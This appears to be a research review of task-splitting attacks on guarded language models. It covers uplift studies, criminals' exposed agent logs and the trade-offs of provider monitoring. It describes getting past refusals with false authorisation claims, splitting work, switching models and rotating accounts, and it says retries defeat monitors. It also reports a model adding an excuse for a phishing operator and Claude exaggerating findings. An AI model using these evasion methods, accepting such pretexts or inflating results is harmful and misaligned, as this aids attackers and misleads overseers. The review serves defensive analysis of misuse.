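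Splitting removed most of the refusals for all seven agents. But the two most capable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed fewer split tasks than the much smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only partly because they refused more often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 52% of the split tasks but refused a request in only 17%. Its other failures were mistakes, which the researchers attributed to overthinking after reading records of the agents' work.

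As a baseline, the researchers gave the whole tasks to an unrestricted version of Llama-3.1-8B, which completed 0% of them despite refusing none. Compared with that baseline, the agents other than Qwen3-Coder had an uplift of between 43 and 68 points, the highest in any of these studies.

That baseline is too weak to represent what an attacker could use in 2026. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and two of the seven agents have downloadable weights. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 16% of the whole tasks with its refusals still in place, and GLM-5.3 completed more split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Someone who removed GLM-5.3's refusals and rented the hardware to run it could split the tasks with no provider watching, or might not need to split them. The researchers didn't test this. If the modified model performed as well as the original GLM-5.3 did on the fragments, access to GPT-5.6 Sol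 would give no uplift.

The tasks also suit splitting unusually well, because the researchers designed them to divide into harmless-looking steps. When they ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark whose 365 tasks began as single requests in other tests, splitting raised completion by 13 to 21 points. The agents already completed about 30% of those tasks without splitting, which left less for it to recover. But the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference in gains, and nobody knows which set is closer to what criminals want done.

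The split tasks took little time to run. GPT-4o planned the fragments automatically, and a complete run took about 36 hours, or eight and a half minutes per task, including time to reset the company's systems. At GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, that is about 18 minutes of machine time per completed task. But every agent started with working access to the company's systems, which an outside attacker would have to obtain first.

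Two other studies spread a harmful task over several steps with the same agent, which is closer to a jailbreak over several messages than to splitting the task across separate conversations. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that coding assistants gave harmful output for 8 of 816 direct requests, but for all 816 when the same requests were made within a programming workflow. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports that pursuing a harmful task over several turns raised completion by up to 107% compared with a single request.

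### Fraud

The evidence on fraud is less alarming for developers of guarded models. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for the UK AI Security Institute on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. Each test was a series of 12 requests that covered a fraud from planning to expansion. An AI judge scored 20,088 responses on two six-point scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how much the information improved on a web search.

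Each series had one version that stated the criminal purpose and another that gave an innocent reason for requesting the same information. The innocent version raised the average score by 0.86 points for readiness and 1.20 points for information. Both versions divided the fraud into the same steps, so the increase came from hiding the purpose. The study doesn't show how much splitting adds to that, because it didn't test requests for the whole fraud at once.

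Hiding the purpose had the largest effect on identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Readiness rose from 1.17, close to complete refusal, to 1.89. The effect was smaller for the other two frauds, which depend on persuading people. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart in such cases.

Most responses gave little or no help. On the readiness scale, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information and 4 is material that someone could use immediately. Across both versions, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For the two models modified to remove refusals, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more.

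With the innocent wording, an unrestricted version of Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score for readiness, at 3.26, though the same small family completed nothing in the simulated company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. The guarded models therefore gave no misuse uplift on readiness, since a fraudster who wanted usable text would have done better with a free model on a private computer. For information, Mistral Medium, one of the ordinary models, scored slightly higher than the unrestricted Llama.

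These low scores may understate what a persistent criminal could get. The requests were fixed in advance, whereas a person would change them after a poor answer. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Experts used their judgement to compare the answers with a web search, because nobody in the study ran the searches.

### The results side by side

The table puts the studies that allow a comparison with an unrestricted model on the same footing, as far as their different measures permit.

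| Test | Size | Unrestricted model alone | With a guarded model | How answers were marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, small unrestricted model | 50 questions | 28% to 33% | 45% to 51% (GPT-5) | Agreement among models |
| Brown and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | 50 questions | 73% | 73% (GPT-5) | Agreement among models |
| Russinovich and colleagues, CyBench | 14 selected tasks | 0, by selection | 8 (GPT-5.5) | Program |
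| Russinovich and colleagues, BountyBench | 9 selected tasks | 0, by selection | 3 (GPT-5.5) | Program |
| Russinovich and colleagues, biology | 8 types of task | 75.3 out of 100, with software | 83.1 out of 100 | AI judge |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | 253 tasks | 0% | 32% to 68% | Mostly programs, some AI judging |
| Mai and colleagues, readiness | 3 kinds of fraud | 3.26 out of 6 | Lower for every guarded model | AI judge |

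The tests with the most reliable marking have small samples. If the 14 CyBench tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 33% to 80%. For the nine BountyBench tasks, the range is roughly 12% to 65%.

The AI judges used in some tests sometimes disagreed with people. In the simulated company, the judge matched a human on 91% of a sample of its decisions. In the fraud study, agreement between the judge and people on readiness was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between human experts. AI judges may also reward detailed, confident writing that is wrong, and a novice attacker would miss the errors too.

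No one in these studies carried out a real attack, produced a pathogen or defrauded anyone, so the figures measure success on tests. The studies also don't price an attacker's planning, software or lost accounts, so the uplift can't be converted into a cost ratio. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 getting consultation to work. If it adds three successes in 43 tasks, as on BountyBench, each extra success costs about $3,300. Over 4,300 similar tasks, the same investment would add 300 successes at about $33 each, plus the cost of the requests.

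## Do real attackers split tasks, and what does it cost them?

Some real attackers split tasks, and a few have broken into organisations that way. But many of the criminals whose records researchers have recovered used an easier method, such as making a false claim or switching to a different model.

### What criminals' own logs contain

The most direct evidence comes from Cisco Talos, which published a study of criminals' AI use in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs of requests on the user's machine. According to Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026), the criminals had exposed these logs online by mistake.

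Cisco Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many people or sessions it covers. It gives counts for only a few cases, including one with 64 sessions, one with five and one with two very long sessions. It chose the cases to cover the breadth of what it found, so we can't infer from them how common any method was. In one case it recovered the operator's instructions and tools but no conversations. Some of the other users may have been honest security testers.

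The safeguards gave little protection, and the researchers saw no sophisticated jailbreaks. Users often just claimed to own the system they were attacking, or to be taking part in a hacking contest or an authorised search for flaws. When one model objected that a mass mailing was close to phishing, the operator replied that the recipients were former users of his own site. The model dropped its objection and added an excuse he hadn't offered. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes another set of logs, covering more than 1,000 sessions, in which an intruder passed off real break-ins as authorised tests.

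The student defenders in the cyber defence competition, by contrast, truthfully said they were authorised, but this did not reduce refusals. That study tested older models and counted refusals request by request, whereas a criminal can keep arguing through a long session.

Claims didn't always work. In the case with 64 sessions, the model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, the same operator said a site was his own, and the model helped attack it.

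Cisco Talos also lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as an effective method. Infosecurity Magazine put this method in its headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, although the researchers put more emphasis on simple claims. Their clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that could carry out a whole intrusion without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full goal. The operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no sign that a model had refused.

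### Splitting in larger operations

A state-sponsored group had used a similar design a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group's software broke each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

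The group's operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to cooperate, so the case doesn't show how much splitting the tasks contributed.

Attackers may also split tasks for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as running the parts at the same time. For an attacker who would have split the task anyway, refusals add only the work of hiding its purpose from each agent. Much of the effort spent on Hephaestus or the espionage software may therefore have gone into automation, which doesn't belong in the cost ratio.

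Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, provides clearer evidence of a link with refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian spyware developer. The developer also broke projects into harmless-looking web-development jobs, and the safeguards were less consistent when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions. This is the best evidence from outside a laboratory that splitting reduces refusals, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments.

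OpenAI similarly said that its models refused direct requests from Russian-speaking malware developers when the requests were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use (IT Brew, 2025). This does not show how often the models answered the developers' dual-use requests.

The same Anthropic report describes four groups that used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. One group, in Yemen, was developing guided rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. All four groups already had access to hardware and the kind of expertise that splitting requires.

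### What the attackers paid

None of these investigators estimated the cost of an attacker's work, but they do describe where the effort went. One novice in the Cisco Talos logs asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, claiming it was for testing a home network. The model objected strongly only after it had supplied a basic version. By then the novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, but had to keep arguing with the model to get the tool repaired. The refusals came too late to prevent the first version but made it harder to maintain. The published account doesn't show whether the novice attacked anyone with it.

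A lack of skill also limited some users. The operator of the mass mailing understood email systems but not programming, and the model spent much of the recorded time fixing faults it had introduced. More skilled users built far more capable systems, and Cisco Talos concludes that existing skill largely determined what people achieved.

Anthropic reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. One of its examples is a French-speaking activist, working alone, who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while the Talos logs include people who got poor results. Anthropic's cases show that one person can now do a great deal of damage, but not how many others tried and failed.

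Attackers who automated their work spent little time on each step. In the espionage campaign, Claude would spend one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person would then review the results for two to ten minutes. But the group had to check Claude's work, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't say whether splitting the tasks made these errors more common.

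Attackers can also reuse a pretext that works. Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model about weaknesses in a hacked system and was refused. The attacker reworded the request once, claiming to be in a hacking contest, then got an answer and relied on the same story for several weeks.

### Switching models and replacing accounts

Another operator in the Cisco Talos logs, who was attacking apps on the messaging service Telegram, spent a long time trying to persuade a guarded model to help. The operator then switched to an unrestricted model, which did the work quickly. In one attack, the operator copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The unrestricted model was good enough for this person, who lost only the time spent arguing with the guarded one.

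Some developers have automated switching between models. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developers added software that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After that, the virologists needed almost no extra effort to get around a refusal.

A researcher planning experiments on bird flu lost more by switching models. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work on its weakest models, and the company estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help from thousands of messages. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in either case intended harm. The cases suggest that how much a user loses depends heavily on which other models they can turn to. The platform could use another company's model that was more willing to help, whereas the bird flu researcher seems to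 have stayed with Claude.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Refusals are not always the reason. For example, a Chinese company that ran deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies, apparently because each model suited its task.

Attackers who are banned have to get new accounts, but this often cost them little. Anthropic reports that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce at least 300 fake news stories, or about ten per account. The virologists' platform regained access within days of a ban. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

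Some attackers don't pay for their accounts. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who were billed for the computing. The attacker's requests were mixed in with the customers' own. If a provider blocks a stolen key, its rightful owner has to replace it, so this kind of ban also burdens legitimate users.

### When every request is ordinary

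Some harmful projects need only help that models give everyone, so there is no refusal to get around. In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. He asked a series of separate questions, but neither account suggests that ChatGPT had refused a larger request or that he had split one to avoid a refusal.

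Job fraud is similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reported that the company had banned accounts linked to several suspected schemes to get IT jobs by deception, whose users had asked for help with supporting materials. Honest applicants want much the same help with a CV or a covering letter, so most such requests have an obvious matched control. The deception is about who is applying, and any applicant needs the two documents separately anyway.

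In a case from Anthropic, a purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers. Each request for a quote or a supplier's details looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. This is evidence against deliberate splitting, because someone dividing the work to hide its purpose from the model would probably not have asked for those briefings.

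In such cases, safeguards that act on single requests add no work or expense for the attacker. The best sign that an attacker split a task deliberately would be a refusal of the whole task followed by requests for its parts. The Iranian developer's case is the closest published example of this pattern.

### Who is missing from the records

The Talos logs cover only people who used AI enough to leave records and were careless enough to expose them. Company reports have a different bias, because they cover people who were caught. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. A provider that never connects the parts of a well-split task won't report it, so company reports probably undercount successful splitting.

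The Talos logs also leave out most people whom refusals deterred. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for help with a crime. After the first refusal, 900 give up, and 95 of the other 100 eventually get what they want. In logs from those 100, safeguards would appear to fail 95% of the time, even though they stopped more than 90% of the people who asked. But if the 900 had moved to an unrestricted model instead of giving up, the safeguards would have prevented very little. The Talos logs are consistent with both possibilities.

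The companies also have an interest in making their products look good. Anthropic says it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these operations, apart from one case of illicit copying, and points to their stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, more than halfway through the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Its admissions that safeguards failed are more convincing, because they don't make the company look good. Cisco sells security products, so it may also benefit when one of its researchers tells Axios that companies shouldn't trust a model's safeguards.

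Even a genuine refusal may not have prevented anything. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which suggests those operations didn't depend on ChatGPT for planning.

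To measure deterrence, providers would first have to track what users do after a refusal. They could count how many reword the request, split it, return under another name or stop, and compare records with competitors to see where those who stopped had gone. Providers already share information occasionally. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. But comparing records wouldn't show whether someone had switched to an unrestricted model on their own computer.

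Researchers could also start from crimes instead of AI accounts. If police examined the devices of everyone arrested for a certain kind of fraud, they could count how many had asked a guarded model for help and how many it had refused, and find out what those people did next. This would include offenders who switched to private models or carried on without AI, but not anyone who abandoned the crime after a refusal. Researchers might detect that group only through a fall in the number of crimes after a provider tightened its safeguards, and they would need to compare that fall with the trend in a similar kind of crime that the change didn't affect.

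## Can a provider detect split tasks without blocking legitimate users?

A filter that reads single requests can't distinguish a good fragment from its matched control, so providers can turn to stateful monitoring, which takes earlier requests into account. A question about a small motor means little by itself, but it means more if the same person has just asked about batteries and wall sensors. The monitor has to identify which requests belong together. It lets the attacker through if it misses a connection, and it blocks innocent people if it connects strangers who happen to ask about related things.

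### Judging requests one at a time

Brown and colleagues found that single requests reveal little. They tested Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, on fragments of questions that leading models refused and fragments of questions they answered. The filter's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.60 for the fragments and 0.71 for jailbreaks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

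Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 for fragments and 0.89 for jailbreaks. A real provider would rarely have such good examples of the attack it faces. The test was also fairly easy because the harmful and harmless fragments came from different questions, so the filter could learn to tell them apart by subject matter.

### Watching one user over time

Brown and colleagues then added a memory to the monitor. For each user, it stores the requests that the filter rated most suspicious, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400 requests. When a new request arrives, a second model uses the stored requests to classify the user as an attacker or not. The provider refuses later requests from users classified as attackers.

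When the larger model, Llama-3-70B, judged users by their request histories instead of judging single requests, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small trained filter as the judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a monitor may need a fairly capable model to make use of a history. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because many harmless requests in a row can't displace the suspicious ones. Even so, when attackers' histories contained many harmless requests, false alarms rose considerably for every judge tested.

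A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can also flag far more legitimate users than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 625 legitimate users for every attacker it caught.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that work within a single conversation. After each request, the monitor rereads the conversation so far and estimates how likely the user is to have a harmful goal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested versions of these monitors among 17 configurations in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). They used a model to turn Chen and colleagues' split tasks into full transcripts of an agent at work. The simplest version of the monitors had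 an AUC of 0.945 and caught 94% of the harmful transcripts.

To catch that many, the monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts, and a provider that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt up to that share of harmless conversations. The transcripts may also be easier to sort than real traffic, because a single model wrote the agent's side of all of them and simulated the agent's tools.

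The benchmark also measures when a monitor first flags a harmful transcript. Pramod and colleagues mark a window in each one, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the overall goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside this window in only 33% to 50% of cases. In nearly all the other cases they caught, the first flag came before the window. An early flag still stops an attacker, so these figures understate the monitors' value for security. But many early flags were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Honest users may take the same steps, and a provider would have little evidence for banning anyone at that point.

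### Searching across conversations and accounts

An attacker who uses several conversations or accounts leaves only part of the plan in each. The provider then has to search everyone's requests for the other parts. An ordinary search looks for similar wording or topics, but parts of the same plan can look unrelated, like the robot builder's questions about batteries and wall sensors.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small search model to group requests by purpose. Given a new request, it finds the earlier ones most likely to belong to the same plan, and a guard model evaluates them together. In a test with reworded requests, one of the guard models flagged 52% of the harmful ones when it was given one related request and 74% when it was given five. About 91% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

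The 91% figure depends on how common harmful requests were in the test. If half the test requests were harmful, the guard wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. In traffic with one harmful request per 1,000, only about 1% of the requests the same guard flagged would be harmful.

Liao and colleagues also hid their test fragments among 50,000 real user requests. The search model's top result belonged to the same plan 96% of the time. When they added five similar-looking requests with other purposes for each fragment, the figure fell to 77%. Unrelated traffic had little effect on the search's accuracy, but a provider with many customers in the same field would also receive many similar-looking requests.

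Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts in real time:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request, with its conversation so far, a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest group of earlier conversations. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
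3. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. The system adds up their scores, so several mildly suspicious conversations can count as much as a very suspicious one.
4. When a group's total passes a threshold, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The last step is slow, but about 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay. The test used hacking exercises that an automated attacker had divided among separate accounts. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

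| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The gain is modest and shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A real provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even a 1.5% refusal rate would affect about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in one sample. Those conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, which are easier to tell from hacking than a professional security tester's work.

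The monitor also caught jailbreaks, although Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had not designed it to. Six people attacked it for two months and tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak under different accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) reports far fewer false alarms. Its monitor uses no account information. One part groups requests that seem to share a harmful purpose, and another checks that the monitor isn't just reacting to a shared topic. The monitor recognised more than 76% of harmful plans while flagging less than 0.2% of harmless requests. However, those harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, so few would have asked for the same help as an attacker's fragment. The same lead researcher later tested TwinGate against matched controls and found no usable setting.

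### Many chances to catch one person

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, that a monitor doesn't have to be very accurate, because an attacker who needs many answers has to escape notice every time.

His main example is a separate service for biology questions. Customers prove their identity with a passport or similar document and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Automated monitors rank the requests, and experts read the most suspicious 0.1%. If they find an attempt to make a weapon, the provider bans the customer permanently and contacts the police.

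Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests to build a weapon, and the monitors have only a 5% chance of sending each one to an expert. The chance that all 100 escape review is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. The result depends heavily on how many requests the attacker needs.

| Requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
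| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Greenblatt doubts that a few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that others may disagree. Three consultations were enough in one case in Russinovich and colleagues' hacking tests.

Honest customers would pay more and lose some privacy, but an expert who reads a harmless request can let it through. If a customer sent 1,000 requests of average suspiciousness, an expert would read about one. Experts would read many more requests from people who study dangerous pathogens.

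The 99.4% figure depends on an unstated assumption that the monitors' chance of catching each request is independent of the others. In practice, a monitor that misses one request may miss similar ones for the same reason. If half of all attackers write in a way that the monitors never notice, and the monitors catch 10% of the other half's requests, the average is still 5% per request, but the provider catches only about 50% of attackers. Greenblatt proposes combining several different monitors, which should make shared blind spots less likely, and having experts test the system with about 50 harmful requests.

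Splitting a task also makes it harder for the expert to recognise a harmful request, because a well-chosen fragment looks like a legitimate question even to them. Seeing the customer's other requests would help, but only if they all come from one account.

The argument also depends on bans lasting. If a banned attacker can return at once under another name, a 5% chance of detection on each request only raises the number of requests needed for 100 answers from 100 to about 105. Greenblatt recognises that bans would be weaker for cybercrime, because a provider may not be able to check the identity of everyone who uses its main model. He thinks the provider could tolerate more missed requests in that case, since the damage from cheaper hacking builds up over many thousands of requests.

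### When the provider cannot link accounts

Sun and colleagues examine what happens when attackers can open accounts that the provider can't link. Suppose a provider receives questions about a battery, a motor and a sensor from three new accounts. The accounts might all belong to one robot builder, or to a cyclist, a wheelchair owner and a driver fitting a parking aid. If the provider's records are the same either way, even the most capable monitor will make the same decisions in both cases.

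Checking the model's draft answers wouldn't help, because the provider would still be working from the same requests. Sun and colleagues therefore ask how well an ideal monitor could do. It knows exactly what help each request would provide, remembers every earlier request and has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't know who will combine the answers. They prove that

attack success ≥ 1 − B / D

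where B is the average number of matched controls that the provider blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

The robot example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 30 legitimate users ask for the same help with batteries as the robot builder, 12 for the same help with motors and 20 for the same help with sensors. The builder needs all three, so the provider can concentrate on motors, which the fewest legitimate users need. Because it can't tell which of the 13 motor requests is the builder's, it has to block all of them, including the 12 legitimate ones, to be sure of stopping the builder. If it blocks them only half the time, it blocks six legitimate requests on average, and the builder succeeds half the time. D is the sum, over all harmful tasks, of the number of legitimate requests for the part that the fewest legitimate users need.

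Sun and colleagues applied this to 91 programming tasks with harmful purposes, which had 365 parts in total. They assembled 11,393 matched controls, and D was 1,998.

| Matched controls blocked | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|
| 1% (114) | 94% |
| 5% (570) | 71% |
| 10% (1,139) | 43% |
| 17.5% (1,998) | 0% |

The formula gives the success rate for whichever task the provider protects least. A provider that first stopped the tasks with the fewest legitimate users would do better on average. It could stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.2% of matched controls, rather than 4.4%. A provider can also block fewer matched controls when several harmful tasks need the same part. If tasks shared 80% of their parts, it would have to block 13.4% of matched controls to stop all of the tasks, rather than 17.5%.

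The formula holds only if attackers get a single attempt at each part and have no other way to complete the task. Their requests must also be indistinguishable from the matched controls in content and in the accounts that send them.

### Regular customers and repeated attempts

A provider can do much better if legitimate users are recognisable. Engineers at a wheelchair company might ask about motors every week from the same accounts, while the robot builder asks from a new one. The provider could then answer the regulars and block newcomers who ask for the same help. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tried, this stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of matched controls.

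Most arrangements were less favourable. Sun and colleagues divided the legitimate requests among accounts in 800 random ways and let the provider block 1% of them. In the median case, 80% of attacks still succeeded. The method also disadvantages honest new customers, because they have no history. A freelance engineer with a single question about motors would look just like the robot builder.

The provider loses most of the advantage if attackers can retry. In the most favourable arrangement, with 1% of requests blocked, attack success rises from zero to 37% if attackers can try each part twice, and to 92% if they can try 16 times. In the median random arrangement, it rises from 80% to almost 99% with 16 attempts. To keep an attacker out, the provider has to block every attempt. Honest newcomers who are blocked also try again, so the provider reaches its 1% limit while protecting fewer tasks.

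This result comes partly from counting every blocked request, so a newcomer who is refused 16 times counts 16 times. Sun and colleagues show that if each legitimate user counts once, and only when every attempt fails, retries don't worsen the trade-off for an ideal monitor. A provider that cares mainly about how many people it shuts out could therefore keep refusing and do as well as before. But this second count leaves out people who try 16 times before getting an answer, and they have also lost something.

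Retries also help attackers get past real monitors, because the monitors' decisions vary with the wording or the account. Suppose an attacker needs four parts and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. With up to ten attempts per part, the attacker gets all four 63% of the time, and with up to 20, 95% of the time. The attacker also learns from each decision, while the provider never finds out whether it blocked the right person. In a simulation, attackers who learned only from whether their requests passed succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach.

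### Ten policies tested

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defence. Each was allowed to block up to 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The researchers set the thresholds on one group of tasks and applied them to others, some of similar kinds and some of new kinds. The table gives the results when attackers had one attempt.

| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched controls blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matched controls blocked |
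|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard safety filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| List of the help already given | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
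| Comparison with known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of each part | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within the limits stopped more than a few per cent of attacks. The policies that stopped many attacks did so by blocking a large share of matched controls. At the highest density of matched controls tested, attackers given a second attempt succeeded every time on new kinds of task against every policy that stayed within the limits.

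To find out whether the policies could tell attackers from legitimate users at all, Sun and colleagues calculated

separation = share of attackers' requests blocked ÷ share of matched controls blocked

A separation of 1 means the policy blocks harmful and legitimate users equally often. Across 1,381 settings on the new kinds of task, the median was 1.03. Most of the policies distinguished requests for the protected help from unrelated traffic well, with AUCs of up to 0.99, but they could not distinguish harmful users from legitimate users who requested that help.

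A separation of 1 can still hurt attackers more than legitimate users if nobody can retry. If the provider blocks 10% of requests, a legitimate user who needs one part gets it 90% of the time, while an attacker who needs four gets them all only 66% of the time. Free retries remove this difference, because both then average the same number of attempts per part.

The results for the policy with exact knowledge depend heavily on how it links accounts. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of matched controls, because it combined strangers' requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no legitimate requests, but attackers who used a new account each time always succeeded. If a monitor could identify who would combine the answers, it could stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests.

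The test put some of the designs at a disadvantage. Four of them, including the versions of Chen and colleagues' monitor and the one that groups conversations across accounts, used a very small model as a judge, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched controls began with more than 400 characters of background, so the judge usually didn't reach the actual request. Removing the background didn't help the judges tell attackers from legitimate users, but better versions might still recognise harmful combinations more reliably. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than the table for situations that meet its assumptions.

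### How realistic are the assumptions?

The 17.5% comes from Sun and colleagues' data, and a real provider's figure could be much higher or lower. The tasks were synthetic programming exercises. A model wrote the matched controls by putting the attackers' requests into legitimate settings, and the researchers kept only tasks for which every part had at least ten controls. This excluded any harmful task with a part that hardly any legitimate user needs. A provider could stop such a task by blocking that one part, with little effect on legitimate users. Some work with dangerous pathogens may include a part like this, but most programming help probably doesn't.

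Sun and colleagues varied the number of matched controls. With only one control for each attacker request, the running-summary policy reduced attack success on new kinds of task to 40% while staying within the limits. With five attempts, success rose again to 84%.

People who need the protected help may also be a tiny share of all users. In one of the tests, 0.061% of harmless requests were for this help. Blocking a quarter of those, which was enough to stop every attack, would have affected about one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way understates the burden of the policy. A provider might still accept that burden to prevent an epidemic, as Anthropic did with its biology blocks on Fable 5, although most of it would fall on specialists.

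The theorem assumes that attackers look exactly like legitimate users, which is probably too pessimistic for many real cases. Attackers reuse wording, pay for several accounts with the same card, or use the accounts in a regular pattern. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, and the red team that attacked Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor left similar traces. The theorem applies only to attackers careful enough to leave no useful trace, though they may also be the most dangerous.

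A provider can also act after it has answered. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker has every part, because the provider can't take its answers back by blocking the attacker later. But a project that continues for months gives investigators time to connect the accounts, and the risk of arrest may deter some people even if they already have the answers they need.

### Making accounts costly

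Greenblatt's argument and Sun and colleagues' theorem reach opposite conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about accounts. If each person can have only one account, getting caught on any request can end an attacker's whole project, whereas an attacker who can open free, unlinked accounts loses only that request. Most real services fall between these two cases, and where they fall depends partly on the price of a new account.

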